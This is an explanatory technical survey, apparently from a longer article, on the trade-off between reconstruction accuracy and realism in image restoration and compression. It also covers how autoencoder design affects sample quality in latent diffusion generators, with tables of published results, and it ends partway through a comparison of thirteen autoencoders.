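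| Estimate | Variance | Squared error | Loss of PSNR in dB | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.153 |
| 0.6Y | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Draw from the posterior | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Draw that ignores Y | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Y/2 is the posterior mean and has half the variance of X, which makes it the counterpart of a blurred image. Y/√2 restores the full variance and lowers PSNR by 0.7 dB. A posterior draw, which is Y/2 plus fresh noise with a variance of 0.5, lowers it by 3 dB. The row for 0.6Y shows the convex shape, with 4 percent more error than Y/2 but 80 percent less divergence.

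Rescaling works here because Y/2 already varies with X, so amplifying it restores the missing variation. Rescaling would not work on the grey cloth, which has no variation to amplify.

### Sixteen algorithms and a competition

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms on BSD100, including versions of SRResNet and SRGAN. They measured distortion in six ways, including SSIM and the distance between VGG features. For perceptual quality they used NIQE, which measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs, without needing the original image. Whichever distortion measure they used, no algorithm had both very low distortion and a very good NIQE score. Among the algorithms closest to achieving both, better NIQE scores came with higher distortion. Among those farther away, both could improve together.

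The most realistic algorithms had nearly √2 times the root mean squared error of the most accurate ones, a difference of almost 3 dB. This matches the theoretical limit, but it does not show that the most realistic algorithms had reached perfect realism, since people still rated SRGAN's images well below the originals. The empty region also reflects only the algorithms that existed at the time.

Changing the weight of a GAN loss gives some control over the balance between accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli trained networks to remove noise from MNIST digits by minimising squared error plus λ times a GAN loss. As λ increased, the digits changed from blurred and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of these networks had the same squared error as a method that chooses the most probable digit image, but much better perceptual quality.

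*2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (Blau, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test of the trade-off, in which 21 teams enlarged 100 photographs fourfold. The organisers set three limits on the root mean squared error and looked for the best perceptual index under each. This index combines NIQE with another score that needs no original image, and lower values are better. Errors in the table are in brightness levels.

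| Error limit | Winning team | Error | Approximate PSNR in dB | Perceptual index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | IPCV | 11.48 | 26.9 | 2.709 |
| 12.5 | TTI | 12.40 | 26.3 | 2.199 |
| 16 | SuperSR | 15.30 | 24.4 | 1.978 |

The results follow a convex curve, like the one in the theorem. Entries under the strictest limit improved the index by 45 percent over EDSR, a network designed for accuracy, with only 7 percent more error. SuperSR's entry had 23 percent more error than TTI's winning entry, but its index was only 10 percent better. Another TTI entry had an index of 2.040, close to SuperSR's, with an error of only 13.17.

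Several entries beat the earlier methods EnhanceNet and CX on both accuracy and perceptual quality. Those methods were therefore well short of the theoretical limit, and researchers could still improve both scores at once.

Blau and colleagues then asked 35 people to rate the images of 12 algorithms on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 4 (definitely real), without showing them the originals. Most ratings of EDSR's images were "definitely fake", and no algorithm received a large share of "definitely real" ratings. Across the ten challenge entries in the study, PSNR and SSIM tended to rank the algorithms in the opposite order from people. The perceptual index had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, although it was less reliable for algorithms with similar errors. LPIPS matched the ratings overall but not among the most realistic algorithms.

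The best balance also depended on the photograph. EDSR's output looked good on a building with many straight edges, but raters disliked the output of the methods with the loosest error limit, which tend to distort such structures. On carved stone, which has a fine, irregular texture, these methods did better.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem applies only when the damage loses information. If a method can recover X exactly from Y, as a normalizing flow does when it reconstructs an image, its outputs have no distortion and exactly the right distribution. When information is lost, the strength of the conflict depends on how much. In the Gaussian example, the conflict weakens as the noise decreases.

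The theorem also concerns outputs computed from damaged real images, not samples. For an autoencoder, it describes a conflict between PSNR and the realism of the reconstructions, and it has no direct implication for gFID. It therefore cannot explain why a VAE with holes in its latent space produces bad samples.

### Adding the rate

In super-resolution, the shrinking step determines which information is lost. In compression, the encoder can choose what to discard, and the rate limits how much it can keep. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extend the trade-off to three quantities:

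R(D, P) = minimum of I(X; X̂) with average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D and d(p_real, p_out) ≤ P

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is a lower bound on the number of bits a code needs. Setting P to infinity removes the realism requirement, and setting it to zero requires perfect realism. They prove that R(D, P) never rises as D or P grows and is convex under the same condition on d as before. For nearly all distortion measures, perfect realism requires a higher rate at some distortion levels.

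A source that produces 10 percent ones and 90 percent zeros illustrates this. If the decoder receives no bits, the most accurate one always outputs 0 and is wrong 10 percent of the time. A realistic decoder has to output 1 in a random 10 percent of cases, so it is wrong 18 percent of the time. A decoder that receives enough bits to copy the source exactly can be both accurate and realistic.

Blau and Michaeli saw the same effect in 98 encoder–decoder pairs trained on MNIST with different rates and different weights on a GAN loss. At 2 bits per digit, there are only four possible codes, so a decoder trained on squared error alone produced four blurred images. Decoders that were trained with the GAN loss and given random noise produced varied and realistic digits, but most were not the digit the encoder had received. Adding a distance between neural network features to the squared error reduced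 the conflict between accuracy and realism but did not remove it.

For squared error, they prove that

R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

At a given rate, perfect realism therefore needs at most twice the distortion. A designer could instead keep the distortion fixed and use more bits. For a Gaussian source, halving the distortion takes half a bit more per value.

Blau and Michaeli say this bound is generally not tight, but Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, prove that perfect realism exactly doubles the squared error. The results differ because the two papers define the rate differently. Blau and Michaeli use mutual information. For a standard Gaussian source and half a bit of mutual information per value, the lowest squared error is 0.5 without a realism requirement and 0.586 with perfect realism, the same as for Y/2 and Y/√2. Yan and colleagues count the bits of a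 code that is the decoder's only information about the input. Under their definition, perfect realism would raise the error from 0.5 to 1.0.

Their proof also shows that an encoder optimised for squared error alone remains optimal when the outputs must be perfectly realistic, so only the decoder needs to change. They train an encoder and a first decoder on squared error, then keep the encoder and train a second decoder with a GAN loss. The discriminator also uses the encoder's output, so it can reject a realistic digit that does not match that output. In their MNIST experiments, the increase in squared error was close to the predicted doubling.

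### Starting from the blurred image

In restoration, the cost of perfect realism can be less than double, as Y/√2 shows. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, try to reach this lower cost for photographs. They rely on a 2021 proof by Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, which shows how to construct the most accurate of all perfectly realistic outputs. The construction computes the posterior mean and then moves the posterior means onto the distribution of real images with the smallest possible average squared movement. Their method, PMRF, approximates this with two networks:

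1. Train a network f to minimise squared error, so that f(Y) approximates the posterior mean.
2. For each training pair, add a little Gaussian noise to f(Y) to get a starting point Z₀, and pick a random point Z_t = tX + (1 − t)Z₀ on the straight line from Z₀ to the original X.
3. Train a second network to predict the direction X − Z₀ from Z_t and t.
4. To restore an image, start from f(Y) plus noise and follow the predicted directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

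In the Gaussian example without added noise, the ideal prediction at time t is Z_t · t/(1 + t²). Following it from Y/2 multiplies the value by √(1 + t²), so the path ends at √2 · Y/2 = Y/√2. More generally, Ohayon and colleagues prove that if each starting point leads to a unique path, the ideal version without noise has perfect perceptual quality and no more squared error than posterior sampling. In practice, the method needs some noise, because the results stayed blurred without it.

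PMRF was tested on 3,000 photos of celebrity faces that had been degraded by blurring, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression. Running PMRF for more steps made the restored faces more realistic but less accurate.

| Steps | FID | PSNR in dB |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.81 | 27.67 |
| 10 | 44.39 | 27.02 |
| 25 | 37.46 | 26.37 |
| 100 | 36.57 | 25.81 |

Increasing the number of steps from 3 to 10 lowered the PSNR by 0.65 dB and the FID by 37 points, while increasing it from 25 to 100 lowered the PSNR by 0.56 dB and the FID by less than one point. The FID compares the outputs with a different collection of faces, so even perfect copies of the originals would not score zero.

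With 25 steps, PMRF had the best FID and the best PSNR of the 11 methods compared. DifFace had the next-best FID (38.43, with a PSNR of 24.80 dB), and BFRffusion had the next-best PSNR (26.21 dB, with an FID of 41.53). To rule out differences in network design, Ohayon and colleagues also trained PMRF and posterior sampling with the same architecture and settings. PMRF had lower error than posterior sampling in most tasks, with similar or better realism. For removing noise, a flow that started from the noisy image worked about as well as PMRF.

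Photographs with real damage have no clean original to compare with, so Ohayon and colleagues measured the distance between each output and an estimate of the posterior mean. If the estimate is accurate, the square of this distance differs from the true squared error only by a constant that is the same for every method. On LFW-Test, a set of real photographs of faces, PMRF had the lowest distance (6.14, compared with 9.11 for the diffusion method DiffBIR), but DiffBIR had the better FID (40.97, compared with 49.32 for PMRF).

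## Image generators whose autoencoder became too faithful

When an image generator depends on an autoencoder, improving the autoencoder's reconstructions can make the generator's samples worse. The perception–distortion theorem does not cover this problem because it applies to reconstructions, not to new images.

Most large image generators use latent diffusion, in which a diffusion model works on the latents of an autoencoder instead of on pixels. *AlignTok* (2025) credits the design to a 2022 paper by Robin Rombach and colleagues. Like the two-stage VAE, it trains two models in turn:

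1. Train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct images. The encoder turns an image into a smaller grid, with several numbers at each position. The loss usually combines pixel error, a perceptual error such as LPIPS, a GAN loss and a small penalty on the rate.
2. Freeze the autoencoder, encode the training images and train a diffusion model on the resulting latents. To generate an image, the diffusion model turns noise into a latent grid, which the decoder turns into pixels.

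A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and stores 16 numbers at each position, the latent contains only 4,096 values (16 × 16 × 16). The number of values at each position is called the latent's width.

The decoder can show only what the latent preserves, apart from plausible detail that it invents. If the encoder garbles small lettering, a diffusion model trained on its latents has no correct lettering to learn from. But the diffusion model also has to learn everything that the encoder keeps. In the common variant called flow matching, training mixes a latent z with Gaussian noise ε,

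z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

and minimises the squared error of a network that predicts ε − z. Every latent number counts equally in this error, whether it describes the outline of a face or a barely visible texture. Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, use the word diffusability for how easily a diffusion model can learn a distribution of latents.

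### Wider latents

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, trained three autoencoders that differed only in width. For each, they trained a small and a large generator for 80 epochs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They computed gFID from only 10,000 samples, which inflates it.

| Width | PSNR in dB | rFID | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
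| 16 | 24.76 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 26.75 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 28.57 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Widening the latents from 16 to 64 numbers per position cut the mean squared error of the reconstructions by more than half, but it also more than doubled the small generator's gFID and nearly doubled the large one's. The decoder for the widest latents reproduced photographs best of the three, so the poor samples must come from the latents that the generator gave it.

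The comparison holds the training budget fixed, so part of the gap could reflect slower learning. Yao and colleagues also trained generators with 0.1 to 1.6 billion parameters. The gap between widths 16 and 32 narrowed as the generators grew but was still noticeable at 1.6 billion.

Narrower is not always better, however. Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, varied both the width and the size of the grid. Reconstruction depended almost entirely on the total count of numbers in the latent, whatever its shape. Generation had an optimum for each grid size:

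| Pixels per grid position | Best width | Total numbers in the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 32 × 32 | 32 | 2,048 |

When the latents contained fewer numbers, poor reconstruction limited sample quality. When they contained more, and especially when they were wider, the generator had trouble learning them. Stronger guidance reduced the differences in gFID, but the Inception Score remained worse for widths above 32.

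Some autoencoders replace each latent vector with the closest entry in a learned list, the codebook, so that a generator can predict entry numbers in sequence. A larger codebook plays a similar role to a greater width. In *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an autoencoder with 8,192 entries reconstructed images slightly better than one with 4,096, with an rFID of 0.81 instead of 0.91. But with the same small generator, the smaller codebook gave much better samples, with a gFID of 13.58 instead of 25.43.

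### Stronger decoders

The diffusion model never has to learn the decoder's weights, so a better decoder might seem harmless. In *Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis* (2022), Gu, Wang and colleagues tested this on autoencoders with codebooks. They kept the design of the encoder and codebook, added layers to the decoder, and trained all the parts together. They then trained four generators on each autoencoder, three that were autoregressive and one that filled in many entries at a time.

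| Decoder | rFID | gFID, autoregressive | gFID, larger | gFID, larger, trained twice as long | gFID, many entries at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.45 | 16.97 | 13.86 | 11.49 | 13.26 |
| More convolution | 3.22 | 17.19 | 14.50 | 12.03 | 13.51 |
| Added attention | 2.90 | 17.42 | 14.91 | 12.04 | 14.02 |

The basic decoder had the worst reconstructions and the best samples in all four set-ups, though the differences in gFID were small, at most 1.05.

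Gu and colleagues concluded that training with a stronger decoder had changed the codes. A stronger decoder can use subtler differences between codes, so the encoder tends to store more variation, which makes the codes harder for the generator to predict. To avoid this, they trained the encoder and codebook with a loss that emphasises image content, froze both, and only then strengthened the decoder. This improves the decoder without making the codes harder to learn.

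Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested the decoder's contribution more cleanly by freezing an encoder and training only its decoder further, with an added GAN loss. PSNR fell from 26.1 to 24.4 dB, while rFID improved from 1.6 to 0.5, gFID from 5.5 to 4.9, and Inception Score from 160 to 210. Because the encoder stayed fixed, the gain in sample quality came from the decoder, which had learned to fill in convincing texture while reproducing pixels less accurately.

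rFID and gFID improved together in this experiment but moved in opposite directions in the experiments on width. rFID can improve because the latent holds more information or because the decoder fills in missing detail better, and only extra information in the latent gives the generator more to learn.

Making the networks larger did little to improve samples. In tests by Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, a larger decoder lowered rFID from 1.6 to 1.3 but had no clear effect on generation, and a larger encoder did not help reconstruction and slightly harmed generation. A different type of decoder may do better. *Epsilon-VAE* (2024) replaces the usual single-pass decoder with a diffusion model that reconstructs the image in several steps, guided by the latent. The paper reports better reconstruction and 22 percent better generation, so a more powerful decoder does not have to worsen samples.

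### Too many dimensions, or badly arranged ones

Yao and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difficulty of learning a high-dimensional latent space when nothing constrains how the latents are arranged. They tested this by changing the arrangement while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. Their method, VA-VAE, trains the autoencoder to produce latents that resemble the features of a pretrained vision network, such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, or MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

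A linear map first brings the pretrained features to the same width as the latents. At each grid position, with latent z and mapped feature f, the loss is

max( 0, 0.5 − cos(z, f) )

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training stops pulling a latent towards its feature once their cosine reaches 0.5, so the latent can also encode detail. Another term compares positions with each other, so that patches with similar features also have similar latents. Together, the two terms lowered the small generator's gFID from 29.35 to 24.77 in a short training run, while either one alone lowered it by less than a point.

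| Width | Vision network | PSNR in dB | rFID | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DINOv2 | 24.27 | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | MAE | 26.31 | 0.28 | 24.58 | 9.61 |
| 32 | DINOv2 | 25.81 | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | MAE | 28.41 | 0.19 | 35.49 | 12.93 |
| 64 | DINOv2 | 28.34 | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

At every width, alignment lowered PSNR by 0.2 to 0.9 dB and also lowered gFID, so at a fixed width it makes reconstructions less accurate but improves samples. However, the aligned autoencoder of width 32 beats the plain one of width 16 on both measures, with a PSNR of 25.81 dB instead of 24.76 dB and a gFID of 8.40 instead of 8.80 with the large generator. A designer can therefore use alignment to widen the latent without worsening the samples.

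The width of the latents explains only part of the difference in results. Latents of the same width gave very different results, but the aligned latents of width 64 still produced worse samples than the plain latents of width 16.

Yao and colleagues suggest that alignment works by spreading the latents more evenly. They estimated that alignment made the density of latents vary less from place to place at both widths they measured. But evenness alone does not explain their results, because the aligned latents of width 64 were the most even of the six sets, yet had a higher gFID than all three sets of width 32, including the unaligned one.

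Wider latents consistently gave better samples in *RecTok* (Shi, 2026), a counterexample to the effect of width. The method trains the noisy latents along the diffusion path to carry information about image content, and it reached a gFID of 1.34 without guidance. *Denoising Blocks, Not Tokens* (2026), a paper on text generation, instead found that reducing the latents could help. It kept an autoencoder frozen and discarded the less important directions of its latents, and some reduction improved generation even though it lost information. Keeping only 128 directions made the latents easier to generate but ruined the reconstruction, while keeping 192 gave a better balance.

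### High frequencies in the latents

Skorokhodov and colleagues looked at how quickly latents change from one grid position to the next. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a block of values as a sum of waves, from slow (low frequency) to rapid (high frequency). In photographs, high frequencies are much weaker than low ones. The difference was smaller in the latents of popular autoencoders, and widening the latents strengthened the high frequencies further.

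The relative strength of coarse and fine patterns matters because the noise in a diffusion model is equally strong at every frequency. Suppose a coarse pattern has strength 10, a fine one has strength 1, and the noise has strength 3. The noise hides the fine pattern but not the coarse one, so the model can settle the composition before it adds detail. If both patterns had strength 5, they would emerge together, and the model could not use one to guide the other.

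High frequencies also matter more in latents than in pixels. Skorokhodov and colleagues found that removing them from photographs barely changed the images, while removing them from latents made the decoded images deteriorate quickly. The diffusion model therefore has to generate the high frequencies accurately, even though it generates them last.

The usual penalty on the rate does not solve this problem. It brings the latents closer to a Gaussian, but it does so partly by adding random noise to them, which strengthens the high frequencies. Skorokhodov and colleagues instead added a reconstruction loss for shrunken latents:

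loss = d( x, Dec(z) ) + 0.25 · d( x′, Dec(z′) )

Here d measures reconstruction error, and x′ and z′ are the image and its latent, both shrunk by the same factor, between 2 and 4. Shrinking removes high frequencies, so the decoder must produce the coarse image from the coarse part of the latent. With at most 20,000 steps of this fine-tuning, the FID of a large generator on ImageNet fell by 19 percent and the corresponding score for video by at least 44 percent.

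The result supports the frequency explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the new loss also changes how the decoder responds to resizing. Skorokhodov and colleagues note that *EQ-VAE* independently proposed nearly the same loss, but to make latents change predictably when an image is resized or rotated. *KVAE* (2026) still calls it a working hypothesis that latents need both weaker high frequencies and enough capacity for faithful reconstruction.

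### Latents without semantic order

Another explanation is that the latents are not organised by meaning. Training an encoder on pixels does not push it to give similar latents to two dogs of different colours, and it may place a brown dog closer to a brown sofa. Gu and colleagues argued that reconstruction favours latents that preserve as much variation as possible, while a generator that predicts codebook entries needs latents that are easy to tell apart. They gave a generator the correct codes for the earlier parts of an image and had it predict each next code. With the attention-enhanced decoder, it could predict only a rough colour for the main object.

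*Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) trained several diffusion models on each of many autoencoders. Generation quality correlated strongly with how well the latents separated different kinds of content, and also with their spatial structure. The paper therefore describes diffusability, or how easily a diffusion model can learn the latents, as having several aspects.

Experiments on autoencoders with codebooks give reason to doubt that separability is the cause. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) measured separability by training a linear classifier to predict an image's category from its codes. For two of the four vision encoders, changing the training loss made the classifier less accurate but improved the samples. Spatial structure, measured by how much information one code gives about its neighbour, tracked sample quality better. It rose for the three encoders whose samples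 improved and fell for the one whose samples got worse. A generator that predicts codes from their neighbours should benefit from this dependence.

If semantic order helps, a pretrained vision network could itself serve as the encoder. *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Boyang Zheng and colleagues) as an example of an autoencoder built on a frozen vision encoder. With the encoder frozen, the reconstruction loss can change only the decoder, which rules out the drift towards pixel detail that Gu and colleagues observed. However, the vision encoder loses some fine detail, and *RoAR-VAE* lists several later methods that try to recover it.

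*VFM-VAE* (2025) also uses pretrained vision networks for the autoencoder and reports faster training and better samples with several diffusion models. *Lens* (2026), a paper on efficient text-to-image training, cites evidence that too much emphasis on reconstruction makes an autoencoder favour low-level detail over content, which can harm generation and editing.

### A decoder that has seen only clean latents

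In all these explanations, the generator makes mistakes because the latents are hard to learn. Qiu and colleagues add that the decoder handles those mistakes poorly because it was trained only on the encoder's latents.

One team trained an autoencoder with deliberate errors. In a tenth of the images, they randomly replaced codes with similar entries from the codebook, and the decoder still had to reproduce the original. The share of replaced codes halved during training. Compared with a similar autoencoder trained without errors, rFID worsened slightly, from 0.91 to 1.02, while the gFID of the small generator improved from 13.58 to 9.47. Errors in half of the images were too many and raised rFID to 3.97.

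Random errors only loosely resemble the generator's mistakes, so Qiu and colleagues also trained the decoder on the output of a finished generator. Because a newly generated latent has no correct image to serve as a target, they let the generator replace only part of a real image's latent. This kept the result close enough to the original photograph to use that photograph as the target. For a diffusion model, they added noise to a real latent and had the model remove it. They then froze the encoder and codebook and trained the decoder to produce the photograph from the altered latent.

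| Generator | gFID before | gFID after | IS before | IS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobusTok, large | 1.60 | 1.36 | 305.8 | 300.2 |
| RobusTok, base | 1.83 | 1.60 | 298.3 | 288.0 |
| MAETok (diffusion) | 1.87 | 1.68 | 287.4 | 303.1 |
| LlamaGen | 3.80 | 3.51 | 243.8 | 241.2 |
| GigaTok | 3.84 | 3.68 | 207.8 | 214.8 |

RobusTok is Qiu and colleagues' own autoencoder, and the other three come from earlier work. The gFID improved in all five cases, by between 4 and 15 percent, but the Inception Score fell in three of them. The generator stayed the same, so these gains came entirely from the decoder. They are much smaller than the effect of quadrupling the width, which suggests that an unprepared decoder is a smaller part of the problem. However, the two effects come from different systems, and a decoder might have more to correct when the generator is less accurate.

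### Training the autoencoder and generator together

Training the autoencoder and generator together, with the diffusion loss adjusting the encoder to suit the generator, fails badly when done directly. *REPA-E* (Leng, 2025) reports a gFID of 444.1 for this approach, with precision and recall both at zero. The encoder can reduce the diffusion loss by making its latents nearly uniform across the image, so that they are trivial to denoise but carry little information. LSGM's earlier joint objective reached a gFID of 9.89 in the same comparison.

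REPA-E itself reached 4.07. It trains the autoencoder and the diffusion model together but blocks the diffusion loss from changing the encoder. Instead, it trains the encoder to make the diffusion model's internal features, computed from a noisy latent, match those of a pretrained vision network.

To test whether the joint training contributed anything, Yue and colleagues removed the diffusion loss and the parts of the network that served only to denoise, leaving a small network that predicts DINOv2 features from noisy latents. They then trained a new text-to-image model on each autoencoder and evaluated it with GenEval, a benchmark that gives higher scores when images contain the objects described in the prompt.

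| Training of the autoencoder | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 32,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 11.7 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 47.6 |
| REPA-E | 26.3 | 36.4 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Feature prediction from noisy latents | 24.6 | 39.5 | 51.1 | 60.9 |

The simplified version did as well as REPA-E, so in this setting the benefit came from predicting features from noisy latents. Dropping the diffusion model also reduces the compute needed for training. The comparison does not cover every form of joint training. According to *Lens*, for instance, *Unified Latents* (2026) optimises reconstruction and generation together while training the autoencoder.

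### Information that survives noise

Yue and colleagues extended the idea to pixels. They train their autoencoder, RoAR-VAE, to reconstruct an image from its clean latent, to predict DINOv2 features from a noisy latent, and to reconstruct the image from a noisy latent with an extra decoder. They discard the feature predictor and the extra decoder after training. The noise ranges from almost none to almost complete, whereas an ordinary VAE adds only slight noise.

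Their explanation starts from the directions in which the latents vary. If the latents have variance ν in some direction, then at noise level t the ratio of signal to noise there is

(1 − t)² · ν / t²

At t = 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio in a direction equals its variance, ν, so a direction with variance 4 has four times as much signal as noise, and one with variance 0.25 has a quarter as much. An encoder that must keep information readable under noise is therefore better off storing it in high-variance directions. Yue and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Wang and Pehlevan, which found that diffusion models learn those directions first. They present this as a possible explanation, supported mainly by images of the latents' main directions.

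The table shows how each task affected a generator after 32,000 steps. The score is the average of GenEval and two other benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts.

| Extra tasks for the autoencoder | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.50 |
| Image reconstruction from noisy latents | 59.38 |
| Feature prediction from noisy latents | 62.49 |
| Both | 63.86 |
| Both, but from clean latents | 58.47 |

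The last two rows differ only in the added noise, so noise accounts for 5.4 points of the gain. Predicting features helped more than reconstructing pixels, but doing both worked best.

Yue and colleagues also trained the same generator on other teams' autoencoders. SD3 is Stable Diffusion 3, and FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 are image generators from Black Forest Labs. REPA-E-FLUX is the FLUX.1 autoencoder tuned with REPA-E. The text column gives the percentage of small pieces of text that remained readable after reconstruction.

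| Autoencoder | PSNR in dB | rFID | Small text | Average generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 29.58 | 0.20 | 37.3 | 54.59 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.08 | 0.17 | 52.1 | 52.90 |
| REPA-E-FLUX | 29.89 | 0.16 | – | 61.45 |
| VA-VAE | 26.26 | 0.29 | 7.1 | 61.67 |
| FLUX.2 | 31.52 | 0.11 | 67.3 | 62.73 |
| RoAR-VAE | 32.88 | 0.13 | 69.0 | 63.86 |

Tuning with REPA-E gave a PSNR 1.2 dB lower than FLUX.1's and a generation score 8.6 points higher. VA-VAE matched REPA-E's generation score but lost nearly all small text. RoAR-VAE had the highest PSNR and the best generation score, so an autoencoder can reconstruct images faithfully and still produce latents that are easy to learn.

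The comparison does not show how RoAR-VAE's extra tasks affect PSNR, because the autoencoders also differ in training data and latent size. RoAR-VAE's latents have 32 numbers for each 8-by-8 block of pixels, twice as many as FLUX.1's, which alone should raise PSNR. The generation scores come from short training runs on 256-by-256-pixel images and measure how well images match a prompt, so they are not equivalent to gFID.

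### Giving up pixel accuracy

Zhang and colleagues instead removed pixel error from the training of the latents. Their method, FeaTok, starts from a pretrained vision encoder and maps its output to codes from a codebook. A feature decoder reconstructs the vision network's features from those codes, and its errors adjust both the encoder and the codes. A separate decoder learns to turn the codes into pixels, but its errors do not affect the codes.

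They compared this with training the codes on pixels, using four vision encoders: SigLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The generators used no guidance.

| Vision encoder | Loss for the codes | PSNR in dB | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Pixels | 17.89 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| SigLIP | Features | 17.27 | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| SigLIP2 | Pixels | 18.81 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
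| SigLIP2 | Features | 17.67 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| DINOv2 | Pixels | 20.04 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| DINOv2 | Features | 17.50 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| DINOv3 | Pixels | 20.61 | 0.72 | 2.92 |
| DINOv3 | Features | 17.45 | 0.99 | 1.48 |

The feature loss lowered PSNR for every encoder and improved gFID for all but SigLIP2. With DINOv3, the typical pixel error of a reconstruction rose from about 24 to 34 brightness levels, while gFID fell by nearly half. Training the DINOv3 codes on both losses gave a gFID of 1.98, between the two extremes. rFID improved for the SigLIP encoders and worsened for the DINO ones, so it did not predict which codes made better samples.

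The generator improved further when it began by producing a code that summarised the whole image. The DINOv3 version's gFID fell from 1.48 to 1.39, and the SigLIP2 version's fell to 1.62, below its result with pixel training. The best FeaTok model without guidance also beat RAEv2, a successor to Zheng and colleagues' representation autoencoder, on an average of Fréchet distances in six feature spaces, and it used 38 times less computation for sampling.

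The choice of vision network matters. With MAE, which learned its features by reconstructing pixels, gFID was worse with the feature loss (6.40) than with the pixel loss (5.74). Yao and colleagues had found MAE useful as an alignment target, so a network can help arrange another encoder's latents without being a good encoder for generation itself.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost detail is visible. It may not be needed for generating new images, but a system that edits a user's photograph has to reproduce the parts the user wants to keep.

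### The FLUX.2 autoencoder

Black Forest Labs' *representation comparison*, a technical account of its FLUX.2 autoencoder, names three competing goals: learnability, quality and compression. Learnability corresponds to diffusability, and quality to faithful reconstruction. Compression matters because a smaller latent takes less computation to generate.

The original Stable Diffusion used latents with 4 numbers per position, and the company's models have used progressively wider ones. FLUX.1 has 16 numbers per position and FLUX.2 has 32, according to *FLUX.2*, chrisg777's notes on the technical account. A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face confirms the figure for FLUX.2. According to the notes, FLUX.2's autoencoder also uses features from vision networks such as DINOv2 to give its latents semantic order.

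Black Forest Labs (2025) announced that it had retrained FLUX.2's latent space from scratch to improve both learnability and image quality, and called the result a step towards solving the three-way conflict. Yue and colleagues' measurements support the claim. From FLUX.1 to FLUX.2, PSNR rose by 0.4 dB, the share of readable small text rose from 52 to 67 percent, and the average generation score rose by almost 10 points, even though the latent had doubled in width. The company has not disclosed the training data or the full recipe, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the vision features.

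### Generators without an autoencoder

A generator that works directly on pixels loses no detail in encoding and doesn't rely on a decoder that handles imperfect latents poorly. Photographs also have weak high frequencies, which suits diffusion models. But at 256 by 256 pixels the model has to generate 196,608 values instead of a few thousand, so Skorokhodov and colleagues consider direct diffusion on high-resolution pixels impractical.

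Pixel models also need a way to avoid using too much capacity on invisible detail. In latent diffusion, the encoder discards much of this detail beforehand, and in DDPM, the simplified loss gives it less weight. Widening a latent restores some of the detail without adjusting the loss weighting to match, which may be partly why it harms the samples.

Normalizing flows allow a fairly direct comparison between latent and pixel models. STARFlow, which works on latents, had a much better FID than a pixel-based flow with the same block design, but it may have reached the limit set by its decoder, which a pixel model doesn't have.

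## Thirteen autoencoders compared, and the search for a score that predicts samples

To find out which of several autoencoders gives the best samples, a developer has to train a generator on each one. Reconstruction scores need no generator, but the experiments with wider latents suggest that the autoencoder with the best score may not give the best samples. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, tested this on autoencoders from many teams and proposed a score that predicts sample quality better than reconstruction scores do.

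### The comparison

Xu and colleagues compared 13 released autoencoders, one of them in two versions, for 14 models in total. They trained a small and a large diffusion model of the same design, SiT-B and SiT-XL, on each model's latents for 40 epochs, using ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The exception was RAE, the autoencoder built on a frozen vision encoder, for which they did not train SiT-B. They computed gFID without guidance and with the guidance strength that gave the lowest value.

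*A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) later listed the scores of each model. The table gives those for SiT-XL. Five of the autoencoders were trained only for reconstruction. The other nine had a further aim or constraint, usually based on a pretrained vision network.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction only | rFID | gFID, no guidance | gFID, guidance |
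|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 0.16 | 34.06 | 7.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.21 | 26.38 | 6.31 |
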